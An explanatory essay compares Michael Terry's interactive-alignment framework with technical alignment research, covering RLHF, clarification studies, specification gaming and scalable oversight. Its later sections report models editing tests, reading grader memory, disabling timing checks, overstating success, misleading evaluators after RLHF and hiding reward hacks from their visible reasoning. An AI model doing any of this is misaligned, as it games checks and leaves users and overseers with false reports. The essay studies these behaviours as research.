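# Michael Terry's human-centered view of AI alignment compared with technical alignment research

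## Who Michael Terry is and what his papers mean by alignment

Michael Terry is a researcher at Google DeepMind in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He works in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems and how to design systems for them. Since 2023, Terry and several co-authors have argued that AI alignment, usually a subject for machine learning researchers, is also a problem of interface design. Someone using a chatbot or a coding assistant has to align it with what they want while using it, and the interface makes that easier or harder. Terry and his co-authors call this process interactive alignment.

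More often, "alignment" refers to technical alignment research, which is mostly done in machine learning and tries to make a model's goals and behaviour match what its designers or users intend. Its best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Researchers in this area worry about specification gaming, in which a system meets its objective as written but not as intended. They also look for scalable oversight methods, which would let people supervise AI on work they cannot easily check unaided. HCI researchers now use many of the same words, but they may mean different things by them and so be working on a different problem.

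### From software menus to prompts

Terry earned his PhD at Georgia Tech under Beth Mynatt, then taught at the University of Waterloo in Canada, where he became an associate professor and co-founded the HCI Research Lab with Ed Lank. His old Waterloo page lists courses on user interfaces from 2006 onwards and several papers about software with too many features for anyone to learn. The subtitle of a 2011 paper with Adam Fourney and R. Mann, "Bridging User Vocabulary and System Functionality", refers to the problem that people know what they want done but not what the program calls it.

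He moved to Google's Cambridge office in December 2015. According to a 2024 conference biography, VL/HCC's *Michael Terry*, he was co-leading the company's People + AI Research group (PAIR) and working on human-AI research with Carrie Cai, a frequent co-author. His research at Google also contributed to MakerSuite, the company's tool for writing and testing prompts, according to MIT CSAIL's notice for a seminar he gave there, *Interactive Alignment and the Design of Interactive AI*. The bibliography dblp's *Michael Terry* lists work on tools for doctors and novice musicians from around 2019 and 2020, and mostly work on language models and the prompts people write for them from 2021. It also lists three papers on image attribution, which identifies the parts of a picture that led to a model's output, so he had published on machine learning too.

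Terry was last author of *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a January 2026 study whose byline places him at Google DeepMind. His Google Research profile, *Michael Terry*, was still online in July 2026 but lists papers and no job title, so the January byline is the latest dated record of his affiliation. ML Anthology's *Terry, Michael* also credits him and 20 others with a 2025 position paper on bidirectional alignment, a framework that covers how people adapt to AI as well as the usual work of adapting AI to people.

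### Choosing operations and describing outcomes

The main text for Terry's view of alignment is *AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023). It starts from a simple model of how people use computers. The user gives an input, the system executes it and returns an output, and the user assesses that output against their goal before deciding what to do next.

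Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who wrote influential books on design, described two places where this loop tends to break. The gulf of execution is the gap between wanting something done and knowing how to get the interface to do it. Someone trying to remove red eyes from a photograph faces it while searching the menus. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between seeing what the system displays and knowing what state it is in. The same person faces it afterwards, when they check whether the picture has changed.

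In that example the user still picks the operation. With generative AI, the user can state the goal itself, and the system decides which operations will reach it. The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen calls this "intent-based outcome specification", a phrase that Terry and colleagues adopt. Users no longer have to learn where the commands are, but people were already reporting that they could not work out how to phrase a prompt to get the result they wanted. The paper is an attempt to explain what an interface should do about this problem, which had no obvious answer.

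Users may not have given up choosing operations as fully as the model suggests. Petridis and colleagues asked 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, to write up the same long project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI. The version for the colleague stated the purpose and left room to explore, while the version for the AI was closer to a checklist, with rigid steps and rules about when to stop and report. One participant, who assumed that an AI would "just steamroll right ahead", demanded a check-in at least once a day. When the work takes hours or days, users can't quickly retry a bad prompt, so they try to prevent every misreading in advance. The participants never ran these documents, so the study is good evidence of what people expect from AI but doesn't show what the AI needed.

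### Three objectives and one TODO app

Terry and colleagues attach one alignment objective to each of the cycle's three steps. They illustrate all three objectives with the same request to a code-writing AI, "Write a TODO app".

Specification alignment means that the user and the AI agree on the desired outcome. In the paper's example, the user's request for an app leaves nearly everything open, including the platform, features and appearance. The AI replies that it will write a basic app in JavaScript and HTML that lets the user add and delete items. The user can then correct this interpretation before the AI writes any code. Terry and his coauthors treat this as a loop in which the user states a goal (or the system infers one), the user confirms the AI's interpretation, and the two refine it until it is close enough. They also separate the outcome, a working app, from constraints on it,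 such as code that a beginner could follow.

Specification alignment is separate from skill at the task. An image generator that produces photorealistic pictures still has low specification alignment if it drops details the user asked for. If it included every detail but the picture was ugly, the problem would be its skill.

Process alignment means that the user and the AI agree on how the outcome is produced, so the user must be able to see and steer the process. When writing a program, the AI says which libraries and coding style it plans to use and lets the user change them. One part of process alignment is whether the means are acceptable, either for reasons of safety, cost or ethics, or because the user wants to feel that they still made the result. A user might, for instance, forbid the AI to copy code from its training data without attribution. The other part is whether an ordinary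 person can use the controls. The paper's example is an outline of the program in near-English that the user can edit to change the real code.

Evaluation alignment means that the system helps the user verify and understand what the AI produced. Running the app in a sandbox, an isolated space where it can do no damage, would largely show whether it works. Understanding the code is a stronger requirement, and comments, a plain-language summary or a diagram of the program's structure can help. Terry and his co-authors think this understanding is most worth aiming for when the AI matches or exceeds the user's own expertise.

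The user does not have to settle everything before the AI starts. For a small piece of code, it is often quicker to let the system guess and then correct the result. When an action is costly, unsafe or irreversible, Terry and colleagues want the user to see the plan first.

Two of the three objectives correspond to Norman's two gulfs. Specification alignment deals with the gulf of execution, where users once had to find the right command and now have to find words that the AI will interpret as they intended. Evaluation alignment deals with the gulf of evaluation, which widens when a four-word request returns hundreds of lines of code. For the step in between, Terry and his coauthors add a third gulf, the Process Gulf, which is the distance between how a person would produce a result and how the AI does. Their example is the diffusion model, a type of image generator that starts with random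 noise and gradually turns it into a picture. Hardly anyone makes pictures that way, so a user who wants to intervene partway through finds nothing familiar to work with. A user who is happy with the picture never has to cross this gulf, which may be why it needed no name when people chose the operations themselves.

The third objective, now called "evaluation alignment", was called "evaluation support" in the first version of the paper, from October 2023, though the newer term also appears there. Terry and his coauthors wrote in that version that the objective was not concerned with aligning the AI and its actions. Terry's MIT talk has "Interactive Alignment" in its title but still uses "evaluation support" in its abstract. The September 2024 revision, retitled *Interactive AI Alignment*, uses "evaluation alignment" throughout and explicitly distinguishes aligning a model from aligning interactively.

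Helping a person read code is useful in any case, but it counts as alignment only if alignment is a property of the whole exchange between the person and the system, rather than of the AI alone.

### Aligned to whom, when, and what

Terry and colleagues use a broad definition, in which alignment is the problem of ensuring that an AI produces the outcomes intended by "its creator and/or user" without undesirable side effects. The "and/or" is important because a company and its customers can want different things from the same chatbot.

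Even when only one person is involved, an AI could be aligned to several things. The paper cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who lists instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. In the TODO app example, the instruction is the four-word request, and the intention might be a small private tool for keeping track of errands. Revealed preferences are what the person's choices show, for example that they always keep the plainest version on offer. Ideal preferences are what they would choose with better information and more thought. Their interests might be best served by having fewer apps. Values include moral standards, which also concern other people. Most of the paper's examples are about instructions and intentions, though its provision for acceptable means includes some ethics.

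An AI can be aligned to its maker, the person using it, or others whom its actions affect. Terry and colleagues choose the person using it.

RLHF shapes a model during training, before the user arrives, whereas ConstitutionMaker, a tool that Terry helped to build, lets people steer a chatbot while they use it. According to its abstract on the Google Research profile, people comment on the chatbot's replies in ordinary language, and the tool turns each comment into a written principle and inserts it into the chatbot's prompt. This changes the scaffold (the instructions, tools and interface around the model) but not the model's weights. In a study with 14 participants, people felt that they could guide the chatbot better this way than when they had to write the principles themselves. This finding is from a small group and concerns how users felt, so it does not establish that the chatbots behaved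 better.

The remaining question is whether alignment applies to the model or to the whole interaction. Drawing on Terry's framework, *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that RLHF and similar methods treat alignment as something done to the model, so evaluators test the model and make their claims about the model. But a model can give correct answers that its users have no way to verify. Such a model fails at evaluation alignment, even if it scores well for truthfulness.

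The 2023 paper gives reason to keep the last two questions separate, rather than grouping training with models and use with interfaces. It credits instruction tuning, a form of training that incorporates human feedback, with making models better at interpreting what users ask for. Training can therefore improve the interaction, so designers who care about the interaction have reason to want it.

### What the authors set aside

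Terry and colleagues restrict the paper to one user and one AI, and to the interface needs of someone "directly interacting with an AI to accomplish a specific goal". Because of this focus, they say, they limit their coverage of AI safety, specification gaming and malicious or deceptive AI, which they call "otherwise critical" topics.

Terry and his co-authors knew the technical alignment research they were leaving out. The paper cites work on each topic it puts aside, takes the terms "specification problem" and "control problem" from the alignment literature, and discusses proposals for training AI through debate and for using AI helpers to evaluate AI output. The acknowledgments thank Gabriel for his feedback, and also Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the debate proposal. Because the framework deliberately leaves deception aside, it would be unfair to fault it for not solving that problem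 and wrong to cite it as a solution.

The limit matters even in the TODO example. The AI says it will write a basic app in JavaScript and HTML, and the user approves this plan and expects the code to match. This way of checking the AI's interpretation works only if its reply honestly describes what it is about to do.

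## Telling an AI what to do: specification alignment, RLHF and specification gaming

A request to an AI can be vague ("Write a TODO app"), ambiguous, or wrong about what the person needs. In *Interactive AI Alignment*, the revised account of their framework, Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) want the user and the system to resolve such problems together.

### Agreeing on the goal

In specification alignment, the user states a goal, the system shows its interpretation, and the user corrects it until they are "reasonably certain" that the system has the right goal. A coding assistant may instead infer the goal from the lines around the cursor. Sometimes the user has to adjust. For example, if they ask for code in a language that wasn't in the model's training data, the system should tell them.

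The system can show its interpretation before it acts, while it acts or afterwards. GitHub's Copilot offers code without asking questions first, and the programmer ignores what they don't want. The image generator Midjourney has a command that shows which words of a prompt most influenced the picture, so users can see afterwards how the system interpreted their request and word the next one better.

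Terry and colleagues therefore ask for "appropriate" rather than complete alignment before the system acts, with more settled in advance when a wrong guess would have worse consequences. Complete alignment may also be impossible in principle, because a very general system has no way to show the user everything it can do.

Designers still have to get the system to detect when a request is vague enough to need a clarifying question. How well it does this depends a good deal on how the developer trained the model.

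### What RLHF optimises

The standard RLHF recipe, which Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied to instruction-following in 2022, starts from a model that has already learned from example answers. Raters then see a prompt x with two or more answers and mark which they prefer. A separate reward model learns to give each answer y a score, r(x, y), so that the answers people preferred score higher. The usual way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

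P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a rater picks A. That chance rises to 73% if A leads by 1 point and 88% if it leads by 2. The Terry in "Bradley-Terry model" is Milton Terry, a statistician who published the model with Ralph Bradley in 1952, not Michael Terry.

The reward model learns by minimising this preference loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

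loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the other answer, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. Training reduces the loss, so it pushes the scores towards the raters' order.

In the last stage the language model, π, answers prompts and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts π to make the average of this quantity as large as possible:

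r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π₀ is the model before this stage, and β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from it. When π makes an answer far more likely than π₀ did, the second term grows and reduces the reward. Averaged over answers, this penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. Developers need it because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of answer, and its scores for very different text are unreliable. Without the penalty, training tends to produce strange answers that score well but that no rater would like.

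The objective has no term for the individual user. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer a plain TODO app and 30% prefer one with reminders. The best-fitting scores put the plain app log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, above the other. At the optimum, π gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under π₀ times e^(r/β). If π₀ wrote both kinds of app equally often and β is 0.1, the fully optimised model writes the plain app about 4,800 times for every app with reminders. Real training stops short of that optimum but shifts the model in the same direction, even though three in ten users would have wanted the app with reminders.

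Averaging does this only where the prompt leaves the matter open. A user who adds "with reminders" has changed x, and the raters would presumably have agreed about the new prompt. RLHF therefore fills in whatever the user left out with what raters typically liked, and specification alignment is a way to find out what this user would like instead. (People also change their minds as they use a system, which neither the formula nor a single round of questions allows for.)

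Terry and colleagues see model training and interface design as two ways to close the same gap. Instruction tuning closed part of it, and some coding agents try to close the rest by asking the user questions before they start.

### Models that seldom ask

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined chat logs to measure how often models ask questions. "Grounding" is how people in conversation make sure they understand each other. The logs came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models; Microsoft's Bing Chat; and MultiWOZ, an older dataset in which a person played the assistant. A language model labelled each turn, and the researchers checked its labels against a small sample they had labelled by hand.

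Users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns and the models in 2% of theirs. Users also asked follow-up questions about 16 times as often as the models did. In 45% of their turns, the models instead gave more than the user had asked for. In WildChat, the chance that a user's message was an attempt to fix a misunderstanding rose from 12% to 30% if their previous message had been one too.

The paper's main claim, that models are three times less likely than humans to clarify, compares the models with their own users, who clarified in 6% of turns while the models did so in 2%. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of turns. Their conversations covered different tasks, so these figures don't show whether models ask as often as a person in the same job would. The contrasts in follow-ups and over-answering are stronger. When a person played the assistant, users asked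 only 1.7 times as many follow-ups as the assistant did, and the assistant over-answered in 5% of turns.

Shaikh and colleagues then built a benchmark, Rifts, from 1,740 opening prompts in WildChat. Some of the prompts can be answered directly, while others, such as "I need to remove a heart", plainly call for a question back. The models they tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice. The models were right 96% of the time when they only needed to answer, but 2% of the time when they needed to clarify or follow up.

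The labels are debatable, though. The researchers sorted the prompts with a forecasting model that predicts the user's next move, and it does only modestly better than chance. They kept the prompts where its predictions were confident and correct, but "What causes tailbone pain?" is still labeled as needing a clarifying question, even though many people would be happy with a list of causes. When a small Llama model received instructions on when to ask from a similar forecasting model, its score rose to 54%. Some of that gain was to be expected, because similar forecasts had defined the right answers. The result still shows that a model that rarely asks clarifying questions by default can do so when instructed.

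A small test from May 2026 suggests that telling a model to clarify vague requests does not always help. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Varad Vishwarupe and colleagues at Oxford gave three models 12 vague requests under each of four system prompts. Coders scored how well the models dealt with the vagueness, from 0 to 2. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.25 with a plain prompt, 0.67 when told to clarify first, and 1.17 when told to propose a plan and wait for approval. GPT-4o averaged 0.83 with the plain prompt, 1.00 with the clarifying prompt, and 0.75 with the planning prompt. Llama 4 Scout averaged 0.33 with all four. Twelve requests are few and GPT-4o is a 2024 model, but a designer who adds "ask before you answer" to a prompt should check whether it changes the model's behavior.

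### Turning complaints into rules

Users also show what they want by how they react to a bad answer. *ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023), a tool Terry helped to design, turns such reactions into rules for a chatbot. At each turn it shows three possible replies, and the user can praise, criticise or rewrite one. For praise and criticism it suggests reasons, and the user picks one or writes their own.

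One participant told a travel bot about a week-long trip to Japan and immediately got a full seven-day itinerary. The participant complained that it ignored the user's interests. The tool turned this complaint into a rule that when a user mentions a location, the bot should ask what they are interested in before giving an itinerary.

The 14 participants worked at a large technology company and had all written prompts before. Each spent 20 minutes writing rules for one chatbot with the full tool, and 20 minutes on another with a basic version that showed one reply at a time and gave no help writing rules. Twelve preferred the full tool. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well their rules could guide the bot at 5.8 with the full tool and 4.0 with the basic version, and mental effort at 3.0 and 5.2 respectively. They also wrote more rules with the full tool, 6.8 per bot compared with 4.4.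 With the basic version, people mostly wrote rules after the bot made a mistake, and the rules were often too vague, while rules written with the full tool were sometimes too narrow. Participants wrote some contradictory rules with each version.

Of the 40 rules that came from praise, 37 began as a reason the tool had suggested. One participant, who had disliked an answer without knowing why, said the suggestions gave him "at least one of many potential reasons". So the tool may sometimes record a reason the user found plausible rather than their actual reason for liking or disliking the answer.

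ConstitutionMaker is named after Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method that also uses written principles. In Constitutional AI, the model rewrites answers that break a principle, and the developer trains it on the rewritten versions. This changes the model's weights, which affects everyone who uses it. ConstitutionMaker's rules apply to a single chatbot, and the person who wrote them can read, test and delete each one. They are easier to undo than a change to the weights, but the model may not follow them. Petridis and colleagues note that rules drawn from users' feedback could also supply training data, which would combine the two methods. Participants in their study played chatbot designers writing rules for future users, so even here the rules did not quite come from the chatbot's intended users.

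### Passing the tests without building the app

A system can understand a request and still not do what the user asked. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as specification gaming if it scores highly on the measure being used but the model's developers or users did not intend it. In early cases, the system did not understand what people intended. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a simulated boat that circled to collect power-ups instead of finishing its race.

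Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for a TODO app. The assistant says it will write one that lets the user add and delete items, and the user agrees. It writes the app and some automatic tests, one of which adds an item, deletes it, reloads the page and checks that the list is empty. This test fails because the delete button hides the item without removing it from storage. The assistant then edits the test to expect one item, runs it again and reports that all tests pass. The app is still broken, even though the assistant stated the goal correctly and the user confirmed it.

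Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* to measure how often models cheat in this way. They took coding tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, a test might require the answer 3 where the instructions imply 2. They told the models to follow the instructions over the tests, so any model that passed had cheated. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of tasks involving large, realistic codebases, but on only 2.9% of a set of short programming puzzles. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

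It is harder to establish whether the models know that users would object. The best evidence is *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the independent evaluator METR on its tests of OpenAI's o3 and other models. One task asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the grader's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the timing check. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, o3 consistently said that its hacks were what the user wanted.

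A "no" afterwards rules out the simplest explanation, that the model couldn't identify what the user wanted. It doesn't prove that the model represented the plan as cheating while writing the program, since the question may have led it to reassess the plan. METR also raises the possibility that models treat such tasks as games in which clever tricks are fair.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues studied specification gaming beyond coding tasks, in eight settings. In one, an agent that is short of its sales quota can reach it by recording a sale that doesn't count. In another, the agent has to summarise an article, but the file is empty and an automatic check will accept any summary in the right format. Every leading model they tested gamed the task at least sometimes in most settings. They also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found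 that this training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%.

This also happens outside tests. Rogero cites an August 2026 study by the research group Transluce, which found that coding assistants overstated their success in real users' sessions. METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention, and 25 of them involved both overreach and deception. A list of incidents can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is.

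### Asking first as a defence

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that specification alignment deals with part of this problem. They write that it "prevents specification gaming at the front end" because the system elicits what the user really wants instead of optimising for a guess. The word "prevents" may be too strong. They pair specification alignment with help for users in checking the answer and attention to who does the work of fixing mistakes.

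It is partly right, because some gaming happens when nobody has said what to do if a task goes wrong. In the empty-file setting, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told the models to skip anything they couldn't solve, and the rate of gaming fell below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. On the programming puzzles with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. A good clarifying question, such as "What should I do if a test looks wrong?", would have led the user to give the same instruction.

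Stricter instructions helped much less on the larger codebases, lowering GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting GPT-5 stop and flag the task for a human brought the rate down to 9%, but the same option helped Claude Opus 4.1 far less. In METR's tests on one task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. With 20 runs per prompt, the increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the clearer instructions helped.

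Asking users about their goal can't be expected to fix these cases, because the goal was already clear. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider a system that optimises for its guess at what the user wants, which a conversation can correct. But during the developer's training, before the user was involved, the model may have learned to pursue something else, such as passing tests or pleasing a grader. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores on these evaluations. The habit seems to have come from training. Users can forbid particular tricks, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues observe that in real use they wouldn't know all the tricks to forbid.

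A defender of specification alignment can reply that an explicit request makes gaming easier to catch, even if it doesn't prevent it. If the user and the assistant in the TODO case had agreed in writing that a deleted item stays deleted after the page reloads, the edited test would contradict that agreement, and anyone could find the fault by deleting an item and reloading. Without the agreement, the assistant could pass off hiding items as a design choice. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues can call every pass a cheat only because their instructions are explicit.

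This is a good argument, but someone still has to find the contradiction. Zhong and colleagues had other language models look for cheating, and these monitors caught 86–89% of it on the short puzzles but only 42–65% on the large codebases, even though in both the written instructions conflicted with the tests.

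## Checking how an AI worked and what it produced: user verification and scalable oversight

An agreement about what the TODO app should do is only useful if someone can check the result against it. Process alignment lets the user see and change how the AI does the work, and evaluation alignment helps them examine what it produced. Machine learning researchers have developed their own checking methods, mainly for training, which Terry and colleagues expect to help users too.

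### Steering through a surrogate process

Some controls act directly on the AI's process. PromptPaint, a research tool for generating images, lets the user apply one prompt to the first third of the generation and another to the rest. A coding assistant could let the user choose between a fast model and a slower, more capable one. Users may not know which process they prefer until they see a result, so Terry and colleagues want them to be able to align on the process both before and after the AI produces one.

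Users have no such control over most of what a model does. For these cases, Terry and his coauthors propose a surrogate process, a simpler version of how the model produced the result that the user can read and edit. The name comes from surrogate models, which researchers build as simplified copies of models too complex to interpret.

Their main example is a spreadsheet tool for people who don't program, designed by Liu, Sarkar and colleagues in *What It Wants Me To Say* (2023). The user types a request, OpenAI's Codex model writes Python code for it, and the tool runs the code without showing it. A separate program, which is not a language model, then translates the code into a short list of steps in near-English. The user can edit the steps and send them back to Codex, which writes new code from them.

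In the paper's example, a journalist with a table of astronauts asks for each one's average mission length. Some cells in the new column are blank. The steps show that the code divided each astronaut's hours in space by the number of times "STS" appears in their list of missions. STS is the prefix for Space Shuttle flights, so the code divided by zero for anyone who never flew on the Shuttle and left their cell blank. The journalist edits the step to count the commas in the list and add one.

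The blank cells revealed the problem, but the same code also makes mistakes that leave no blank. The astronaut Joseph Acaba has 3,307 hours over two missions, one on the Shuttle and one on a Soyuz, so his average should be 1,653.5 hours. Counting "STS" finds only the Shuttle mission and gives 3,307, which looks plausible. Someone who reads the step can catch this error too.

The steps reliably describe the code because a fixed procedure generates them from it, although the procedure covers only common operations. Editing the steps is less reliable because Codex has to interpret the edited version. When Liu and colleagues sent unedited steps back to Codex, the new code gave the same output as the original about 85% of the time.

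Liu and colleagues tested the tool with 24 people. Half used it as described, and half used a version that advised them to break the task into steps themselves. The translated steps helped people recover from failures and feel more confident and in control. Terry and colleagues say the steps support all three of their objectives, because the steps show how the system interpreted the request, how it will carry it out and what the hidden code does. Liu and colleagues had the narrower aim of teaching people how to phrase requests. They say they were not trying to explain the model's output, though the steps did explain some of it.

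Terry and colleagues also suggest that a capable AI could work out a more controllable version of its own process. The user would then have to trust the AI's account of itself. The spreadsheet tool avoids this by using a fixed translation.

### Verifying an output and understanding it

Terry and colleagues divide evaluation alignment into two levels. Verification support helps the user check that the output meets their goal. Comprehension support helps them understand the output, which is usually harder. For instance, if a user asks PromptPaint to blend two painting styles, the tool could also produce one picture in each style so the user can see whether the blend contains both.

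Verification can be very hard even for experts. Twelve referees spent four years on Thomas Hales's computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, and could not certify it. In 2014 Hales's team completed a version that proof-checking software could verify. Mathematicians could then be sure that the proof was correct, but it was no easier to understand. Go experts also needed detailed analysis before they recognised that a surprising move by the program AlphaGo in 2016, known as Move 37, was excellent.

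Checking at either level differs from explaining why the AI produced what it did. A user can have a true account of why a model chose a line of code and still not know whether the line works.

### Three proposals for scalable oversight

RLHF has a similar difficulty because it relies on raters being able to tell good answers from bad ones. Scalable oversight began as an attempt to keep human feedback useful when raters can't do this.

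In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training AIs through debate. Two AIs defend opposing answers to a question and take turns making statements, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning side. The judge only has to resolve the point on which the two sides end up disagreeing, not work out the whole answer. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. In a small demonstration, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each handwritten digit. It identified 59% of the digits correctly when the pixels were random and 89% when two debaters chose them.

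In recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed the same year, people first train AI helpers on smaller evaluation tasks. A person judging a novel might read a helper's summaries of the character arcs instead of the whole book. The person's judgements then train a more capable system, which can help with harder evaluations. If a helper's summary leaves something out, the person may never learn of it.

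Process supervision gives feedback on each step of a solution as well as on the final answer. Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tested it in 2023 by training one reward model on step-by-step labels for mathematics problems and another on final answers. They then used each model to pick the best of many candidate solutions. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for the model trained on final answers. Process supervision differs from process alignment, in which the person using the system can ask for different steps.

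In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people who could not read a story answered 88% of questions about it correctly after watching two AIs debate, compared with 60% without help. A known weakness of debate is that a dishonest debater can split a false claim into so many parts that its opponent can't find the flawed one. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published new debate rules designed to prevent this and proved that an honest debater can win under certain assumptions. The proof applies to idealised debaters, but people still have to judge real ones. In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, Shi (2026) still treats interfaces for scalable oversight as a direction for future research.

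### Overseers and users

A training signal combines thousands of judgements from overseers. If overseers wrongly approve one bad answer in five at random, a reward model can still learn which answers are better, because the errors largely cancel out. A user with the same error rate will rely on one bad answer in five, with no other judgements to offset the mistake. Errors that overseers share are more serious for training because they don't cancel out. If overseers all tend to approve confident answers, for example, the model learns to sound confident.

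A developer can pay experts, spend hours on a difficult case and compare several answers, while a user often has one answer and a few minutes to check it. But the user knows much better than the developer what they wanted.

Shi applies Terry's term "evaluation alignment" to overseers, the people who give feedback during training, and argues that researchers have neglected the interfaces for giving this feedback. One interface that Shi describes, DxHF, splits two long answers into separate claims and links the ones that correspond. This could also help users, but the overseer's task ends with choosing the better answer, and a user who has done the same may still not know whether that answer is true.

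### Whether training makes outputs easier to check

Terry and colleagues nevertheless expect the training methods to benefit users directly. They write that debate and recursive reward modelling will "yield AI that produce outputs that are easier for people to evaluate", but they cite no experiment for this. The claim is plausible, since judges are less likely to reward an argument they can't follow, but they may also reward a clear and persuasive argument that is wrong.

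Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on general chat preferences and one on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check code with a few simple tests.

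The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. The students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. Their approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after RLHF, while the share of correct outputs barely changed.

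| Task | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after RLHF | Evaluators' overall error rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on their own tests. Some wrong programs passed all of those tests. In one case, the program written before RLHF passed 58% of the benchmark's full set of tests and the one written after passed 27%, but only the earlier program failed the evaluator's tests.

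Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models were not given the passages. The model being trained usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it, so training could improve little except how plausible the answers sounded.

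They then reran the questions with the general reward model, using the full passages, a newer language model and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the study with human evaluators. The programming result may therefore hold up better. However, the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited answer length, which could encourage dense programs. Wen's team told them that the missing information was deliberate, because real raters don't have time to check long documents either.

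Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute how strong the effect is in a realistic setup. Together, the two papers suggest that the effect depends on how much the judge can see. A judge without the evidence rewards plausible answers, so users receive answers that are plausible but not necessarily correct.

Neither paper tested debate or recursive reward modelling, so Terry and his co-authors' prediction about them remains open. Debate supplies some of what was missing here, since an opponent can point to the passage that an argument ignores. But a user who asks a debate-trained model a question normally gets one answer and no opponent. To give the user the same help the judge had, the interface would also have to show the opposing argument.

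### Whether visible reasoning helps

Terry and colleagues also suggest that an interface could show users the model's reasoning step by step, so they can see how it reached an answer. This works only if the written reasoning includes the factors that led to the answer.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results of this run, which was small and not part of any production model. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of it in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the visible reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly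 constant, so the penalty was probably the cause.

If the two measures track the same behaviour, 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, would have become 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. The hacks visible in the model's reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving.

Cheng (2026) quotes these figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* and adds that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any current model. Such control makes reasoning less dependable as a record, though it is not evidence of concealment.

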